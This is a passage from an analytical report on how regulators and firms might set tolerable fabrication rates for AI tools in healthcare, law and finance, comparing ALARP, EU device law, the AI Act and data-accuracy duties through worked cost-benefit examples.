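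A looser limit is therefore easiest to justify for small losses that the firm itself detects and can afford to repay automatically. A large loss can ruin a customer even if they eventually get the money back, for instance if they had to sell their home in the meantime.

### When many firms use the same model

Suppose 20 banks use AI to read a company's accounts, and each has a 1% chance of getting its debt badly wrong. On average, 0.2 banks will make the mistake, whether or not they use the same model. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least half of the banks are wrong is practically zero. If they all use one model that gives them all the same answer, there is a 1% chance that all 20 are wrong at once.

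A fabrication rate measured at a single bank can't show whether other banks are making the same error, which affects how much harm the error does. If one bank underestimates a company's debt and pays too much for its bonds, better-informed banks can sell to it and the price will hardly change. If 20 banks do so, they can push the price up together, and each may then take the higher price as evidence that it was right.

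The Mills Review, the FCA's July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, concluded that supervising each firm separately is no longer enough because shared dependence on AI creates risks across the system, according to *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026). The FCA's October examples also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). Financial Institutions News reports that a group set up by the Bank of England and the FCA is working on dependence on a few model providers and on how AI could speed up contagion in financial markets.

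Using the same model doesn't guarantee the same mistakes. Banks give their systems different instructions and documents, and in the tests of legal research tools, changing the search method alone changed the error rate considerably. The risk for the 20 banks is therefore somewhere between the two extremes. A regulator could measure it by having all the banks run the same set of documents through their own systems and counting how often the systems make the same error. A bank couldn't do this alone because it can't see the other banks' mistakes.

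SR 26-2 asks banks to consider what happens when several of their own models rely on the same data or assumptions. A regulator could extend that idea across firms and set a stricter limit for tasks where most of the market depends on one model, much as HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people. It could also encourage banks to use different models, which would make errors at every bank at once rarer but errors at some banks more common. If ten of the 20 banks switched to a second model with independent errors and the same 1% error rate, the chance that all 20 were wrong would fall from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance that exactly ten were wrong would rise from zero to about 2%. The change would be worthwhile if an error at 20 banks did more than twice as much harm as an error at ten. That is likely for mistakes that move market prices, but not for wrong fees that each bank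 can refund to its own customers.

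## What do regulators and critics object to?

The examples from medicine, law and finance all compare the cost of a check with the harm it prevents. Some regulators don't allow that comparison, and some critics doubt that anyone can make it reliably or fairly.

### Should cost limit safety?

The European device directives of the 1990s required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The 2007 edition of ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, mentioned ALARP instead, and in November 2010 the European Commission formally objected. CEN, the European standards body, responded with a new edition, *Medical devices* (2012), which left the standard itself unchanged but added annexes listing seven points on which it departed from the directives. According to the annexes, manufacturers could not use ALARP to justify a risk on economic grounds, because the test takes account of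 cost and the directives did not allow that.

Under the annexes, manufacturers also could not claim that warning users reduced the risk, for example by printing "AI can make mistakes" under every discharge summary. The experiments on automation bias suggest that this rule was sensible.

Notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices for the European market, objected to the ban on economic considerations. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), written with industry associations, argued that a strict reading did not tell manufacturers when they could stop reducing risk. It also cited the preamble of the 1993 directive, under which any duty to reduce risk must take account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". The legal argument is strong, but the Commission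 had not accepted the paper when the group issued it.

The discharge-summary example shows why the stopping point matters. A £5 check on each of a million summaries cuts the serious harms from 16 to 4 a year. Suppose the hospitals keep adding checks at the same price, and each one catches three-quarters of what the others missed:

| Added check | Harms averted | Harms remaining | Cost per harm averted |
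|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 4 | £420,000 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | £1.7 million |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 | £6.7 million |
| Fourth | 0.19 | 0.06 | £27 million |

Taken literally, "as far as possible" would require the hospitals to buy all four checks and then consider a fifth. But if hiring more nurses prevented one serious harm for every £200,000, the £5 million spent on the third check could have prevented 25 serious harms instead of less than one.

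A strict rule can also make companies less open. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, quote advice telling device makers to put any analysis of economic impact in a separate document. In other words, companies still weighed costs, but in a document that an inspector was less likely to see.

The EU's current device regulation, adopted in 2017, keeps the phrase "as far as possible" but adds "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer can therefore leave out a safeguard that would do more harm than good. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give an example from ISO's guidance, an electrosurgical unit whose power would have to be turned down so far that it no longer worked. A filter that stopped a clinical tool from answering most questions would be similar. The definition doesn't mention cost, though ISO's guidance accepts that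 a safeguard could make a device too expensive to be available. The guidance also warns against using this to excuse unnecessary risk.

New annexes replaced those of 2012 in December 2021. According to BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*, a manufacturer's criteria for acceptable risk must now comply with the regulation's safety requirements. A company can't adopt ALARP as its policy just because ISO 14971 lists it as an option. In Great Britain, the MHRA still applies the requirements of the 1993 directive, so manufacturers there work with the older phrase, which has no definition. In either market, a vendor would be unwise to cite cost as its reason for omitting a safeguard, although a hospital using the same product can cite gross disproportion under the 1974 Act.

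### The British test in court

The Commission had challenged the British test once before, in workplace law. A 1989 directive gives employers a general duty to keep workers safe and healthy, and its preamble says this aim should not give way to "purely economic considerations". The Commission argued that Britain broke the directive by excusing employers who could show that a precaution was grossly disproportionate. Britain replied that the directive did not require a workplace without risk, that British courts ignored an employer's finances, and that the country had long had among the fewest workplace accidents in the EU.

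The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), but its decision was narrower than an approval of ALARP. The Commission had mainly argued that employers must answer for every accident, even one that was not their fault, and the court found no such rule in the directive. The Commission also claimed that the employer's duty was absolute, yet it conceded that employers need not eliminate all risk. It had the burden of proof and failed to meet it, because it never made clear what the directive required beyond British law. The ruling would not have helped a device manufacturer much, since manufacturers must reduce risk "as far as possible", which is a stricter standard.

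### The AI Act's test

The same argument came up over the EU's AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers of high-risk AI to reduce risks "as far as possible" but, unlike the device regulation, didn't define the phrase. Fraser and Bello y Villarino called this unworkable, because a provider can always add one more safeguard. They expected companies to fall back on the "state of the art", which would in practice let technical committees and the largest AI firms decide how much risk the public should bear.

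They preferred a test of reasonableness like the one in negligence law, where a court considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, what precautions would cost and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. To keep companies from abusing this test, they wanted safety to count for more than cost and any uncertainty to be resolved in favour of caution. They suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise because risk managers already understand it that way.

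The final Act does not go that far. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The article covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably mitigate. It also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. This testing requirement is close to an acceptance threshold, but the provider chooses the number.

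Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads this as in effect an ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") standard, which lets providers stop once further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. Regulators may come to apply it that way, but the Act's article never mentions cost. Using a model that fabricated half as often would be technically feasible even if it were ten times as expensive to run. A provider that refused because of the price would be relying more on Teichmann's interpretation than on the text.

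An amendment to the EU AI Act has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Many uses of AI that writes text may fall outside these duties. Teichmann's list of high-risk uses includes AI in the safety components of medical devices, credit scoring and help with judicial decisions, but a law firm's research tool would probably not count as high-risk.

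Critics who object to counting cost are right that it does not excuse a company for skipping cheap safeguards or protecting its profits, but ALARP (the duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable") already rules out both excuses. An absolute rule against counting cost fails because every organisation stops adding safeguards at some point. The rule still binds wherever legislators have enacted it, and in those fields a company cannot defend itself by arguing that a safeguard's cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, however sensible that argument may be.

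### Duties to be accurate

Some laws require accuracy whether or not a mistake hurts anyone. Data protection law in Britain and the EU requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is wrong. The three wrong dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday did no harm, but each would count as inaccurate personal data under this law.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in a 2024 consultation that the accuracy required of a generative model's output depends on how people will use it. A tool for writing fiction needs less accuracy than one that summarises complaints about named customers. A taskforce of EU data protection authorities was stricter about ChatGPT the same year. It said that telling users about possible errors was helpful but did not satisfy the accuracy principle, partly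 because people tend to believe what the system writes.

Regulation 17, made under the Health and Social Care Act 2008, requires care providers in England to keep an accurate and complete record for each patient. In its report on the AI Airlock pilot, the MHRA described a tension between this duty and device law. A manufacturer could treat fabrications as part of its product's stated performance, but once the text enters a patient's record, the accuracy duty applies too. The agency said the relationship between the duty and device law needed clarifying.

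The discharge summaries show how much the two approaches can differ. Of a million drafts, 8,000 contain a major fabrication and another 12,000 contain only minor ones. Doctors miss 1,600 of the major fabrications. If they also miss the minor ones in half of the drafts that contain them, 7,600 patients end up with something false in their records, although only 16 suffer serious harm. The accuracy duty covers all 7,600, but a harm calculation counts only the 16. A vendor that had promised fabrications in no more than 1% of signed summaries would have kept its promise, and the hospitals would still be responsible for 7,600 inaccurate records.

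Accuracy duties are not absolute either. They require "every reasonable step", which leaves room for judgment, and a hospital that had measured its error rate and introduced the checks that ALARP requires would have good evidence of taking such steps. But that defence only covers errors that nobody has found. If a patient points out that her record lists an illness she has never had, the hospital has to fix the entry, even if more than 99% of its records are correct. Preferably, it should also fix every copy in other letters and systems.

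This objection is stronger than the one about cost. A tolerable rate can help an organisation decide how much checking to pay for, but it can't make a known false statement acceptable. Completeness also matters, so a hospital that met its fabrication limit by leaving out anything doubtful could still be in breach.

### Borrowed limits

HSE based its bands on the yearly risk of death from work and industry, and even safety engineers regularly misuse them. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) collected mistakes from their consulting work at chemical plants and similar sites. Many came from layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a fault by the chance that each safeguard fails, much like the calculation that links fabrications to harms.

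One mistake is to apply the limit for a person's total risk to a single hazard, which should get only a share of that limit. Suppose a patient's care involves ten AI tools, each with a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000. Each tool is well below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, but together they expose the patient to a risk of 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit. Assigning the discharge-summary tool to a risk band without counting the patient's other risks therefore made it look more tolerable than it should have.

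Another mistake is to confuse the risk to one person with the risk to a population. Some engineers tighten the individual limit when more people are exposed. Stanley and colleagues say this is wrong because the number of people exposed doesn't affect any one person's risk. The total harm needs a separate limit. If a health chatbot had 20 million users and each had a 1 in 2 million chance per year of dying because of it, the risk to each user would be broadly acceptable, but about ten people would die each year. Stanley and colleagues warn that an operator that checks only one of these risks may not have shown that it complies with the law.

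They also point out that individual risk has only one level of severity, death, so a matrix with several levels can't be calibrated against it. The ratings in the NHS matrix therefore resemble HSE's bands in the actions they require, but one can't be converted into the other.

A limit that is too loose leaves people unprotected, and one that is too strict makes a company pay for safeguards it doesn't need. Applying the bands to fabrication requires converting errors into deaths, which can introduce further mistakes. The critics are right that HSE's figures should not become limits for AI errors. However, most of ALARP doesn't depend on the figures, and the bands hardly apply in law and finance.

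### Are the probabilities too uncertain?

A deeper objection is that nobody can do the calculation in the first place. In conventional risk analysis, the total risk is a sum over everything that could go wrong:

total risk = sum of (yearly frequency of each event × its consequence)

Gutfraind and Bier (2025) argue in *From nuclear safety to LLM security* that this is impractical for systems built on language models. The analyst needs a complete list of possible events, and these systems are too new and complex for anyone to write one. An event missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. Attackers make the problem worse by changing their methods in response to the defences.

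Gutfraind and Bier suggest drawing on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that engineers, doctors and others use when they can't estimate probabilities. Several would suit fabrication. A fail-safe system would leave a dose blank and alert the doctor instead of guessing. Under a "checkride", a practice from aviation, an experienced colleague would assess new users before they used the tool alone. A right of appeal would let patients challenge a statement before a third party.

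There is little direct evidence that the catalogue helps against fabrication. In one project, a team reviewed it for a deployed system that answered questions from a database. They judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and had already considered or used another 31%. The catalogue is therefore a useful checklist, but strategies that look promising may not reduce the fabrication rate. Gutfraind and Bier also accept that these methods suit new applications with little data, and that using probabilities may lead to cheaper protection as data accumulates. Adding more safeguards can also create new ways to fail, as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

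The catalogue also includes no rule for when to stop adopting strategies. A hospital that had adopted 30 would still have to decide whether to pay for the next one, which again means comparing cost with benefit.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the price of the safeguard. In the discharge-summary example, doubling or halving three of the assumptions gave a range of 2 to 128 serious harms a year. Suppose a check would prevent three-quarters of them, with each harm valued at £200,000 as before:

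| Price per summary | Cost ÷ benefit if there are 2 harms | Cost ÷ benefit if there are 128 harms |
|---|---|---|
| 10p | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| £1 | 3.3 | 0.05 |
| £10 | 33 | 0.5 |

The 10p check is worth buying anywhere in the range, and the £1 check is worth buying almost anywhere in it with a disproportion factor of 3. The calculation cannot show whether the £10 check is worth buying, so the hospitals would need better data or would have to decide on other grounds. Poor data is therefore a reason to distrust the calculation for expensive safeguards, but not to skip cheap ones.

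Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reach a similar position from the study of safety-critical systems. They write about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models, not about wrong doses in letters. They doubt that many quantitative methods will work well on such unpredictable systems, but still recommend ALARP because safety engineers also accept reasoned arguments without numbers. They worry most about "paper safety", in which a company writes its safety argument to justify a decision it has already made. A calculation full of guesses makes this easier, because the company can choose assumptions that produce the answer it wants.

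### Errors that users can't see

Participants in the MHRA's workshop on fabrication objected that risk frameworks leave out how easily users can detect an error. A pharmacist will probably notice if a draft gives ten times the right dose, but naming the wrong one of two similar drugs at a normal dose could be just as common and dangerous, and much harder to spot. If pharmacists caught 95% of the first kind of error and 40% of the second, the second would do 12 times as much harm, although a matrix based on severity and frequency would rate them equally.

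This gap is easy to fill. Engineers who use failure modes and effects analysis, a method in Gutfraind and Bier's catalogue, often score each fault for how hard it is to detect. The chain from fabrications to harms includes a similar measure, the estimated share of fabrications that reviewers miss. The hospital needs a separate estimate for each main type of error, because a single average that includes obvious overdoses would hide how often reviewers miss mix-ups between similar drugs. The participants' point is stronger where nobody reviews the output. They noted that confidence in risk controls falls further as automation removes people from the process.

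### Who bears the errors?

A hospital that skips a check saves money, while its patients bear the extra risk. Some patients may benefit if the savings pay for more appointments, but those who receive a wrong dose have no say in whether that exchange is fair.

The disproportion factor is a partial answer, because it requires the party that saves money to spend more on preventing harm than the harm is worth before it may leave anyone exposed. But that party still does the calculation. Fraser and Bello y Villarino warn that commercial providers have an interest in resolving every uncertainty in the way that costs them less. They cite Google's 2023 announcement that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it was willing to accept, which they attribute to competition with OpenAI.

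Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users and developers should decide how much risk to tolerate, but that in practice the duty-holder decides whether to accept a remaining risk. The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act would have involved "experts and external stakeholders" in this decision where relevant, but the final article omits those words. Technical standards will fill in much of the detail, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe the bodies that write them as dominated by industry insiders with little experience of human rights. Civil society groups often lack the money to take part, or don't meet the entry rules.

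This is a sound criticism of how organisations apply ALARP, and the disproportion factor alone doesn't answer it. At a minimum, a hospital should publish its assumptions, including the value it puts on an injury, so that patients and outside experts can dispute them. A regulator could also set the factor and the value of each type of harm itself, so that the duty-holder supplies only the measurements.

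### When an average hides a group

A low overall fabrication rate can include a much higher rate for some people. Suppose 5% of patients speak little English, and 8.6% of their summaries contain a fabrication, compared with 0.6% for everybody else. The overall rate is 1%, which might pass a hospital's threshold, but 43% of the fabrications affect the 5% who speak little English.

The AI Act is only a weak response. Providers must "give consideration" to whether a high-risk system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical threshold for harms such as bias and leaves developers, standards bodies and regulators to work out what is acceptable.

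ALARP often helps such groups, because a check does more good per pound where errors are common. But it can leave them unprotected when the group is small and the safeguard has a high fixed cost. Suppose 2,000 patients have a rare disease that the AI handles badly, and one in 1,000 of their summaries leads to serious harm, causing two harms a year, valued at £400,000 in total. A special safeguard that prevented both for £1 million a year would cost 2.5 times the value of the harm prevented, so with a factor of 2 the hospitals could refuse to buy it. If one serious harm in ten were fatal, each of these patients would face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's upper limit for the public, but the average risk for all patients would barely change.

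It is usually cheaper not to use the AI for that group. If AI drafting saves £4 of a doctor's time per summary, writing these 2,000 by hand would cost an extra £8,000. If the doctors made fewer serious mistakes than the AI, the hospitals would clearly have to do it. The patients would lose the tool's other benefits, such as faster letters, so this is a stopgap, and work to improve the system for them should continue.

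The problem of averages is therefore serious but mostly solvable if someone measures the error rate for each group. For a group of 2,000 patients, that may mean checking every summary, since a random sample of all patients would include very few from that group.

### Does a published limit become a licence to err?

An organisation that meets a limit may stop trying to lower its fabrication rate further. Medical device makers did something similar before 2010. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, they normally scored each risk by probability and severity, and did not have to reduce low-scoring risks any further.

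The 2012 annexes were meant to end the practice. They required manufacturers to reduce every risk, even a negligible one, and to weigh all the risks together against the device's benefits. Manufacturers could no longer set their own threshold and ignore risks below it. If one type of safeguard brought a risk down to an "acceptable" level, they still had to add any others that would improve safety. In their paper, the notified bodies resisted this and wanted manufacturers to be able to choose an "end-point", preferably one based on recognised standards.

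Regulators can set a limit and still require improvement beyond it. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the duty to take any further reasonable step continues even in the broadly acceptable band. Under the AI Act, a system must pass its thresholds in testing, and the provider must still reduce risks as far as technically feasible. If a fabrication limit were 0.5% and a vendor at 0.4% could reach 0.2% for a few pence per document, the vendor would still have to make that improvement.

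People may forget the second half of the rule, "and reduce it further where reasonable." They can easily put a number in a contract or an advertisement, as Pieces Technologies did with its error rates, and leave out the rest. Regulators could guard against this by reviewing the limit every year and lowering it as better systems become available.

A hospital that uses an AI scribe already tolerates some rate of fabrication, whether or not it has measured that rate. Refusing to publish a limit would not eliminate the errors, and patients can't object to the rate if they don't know what it is.
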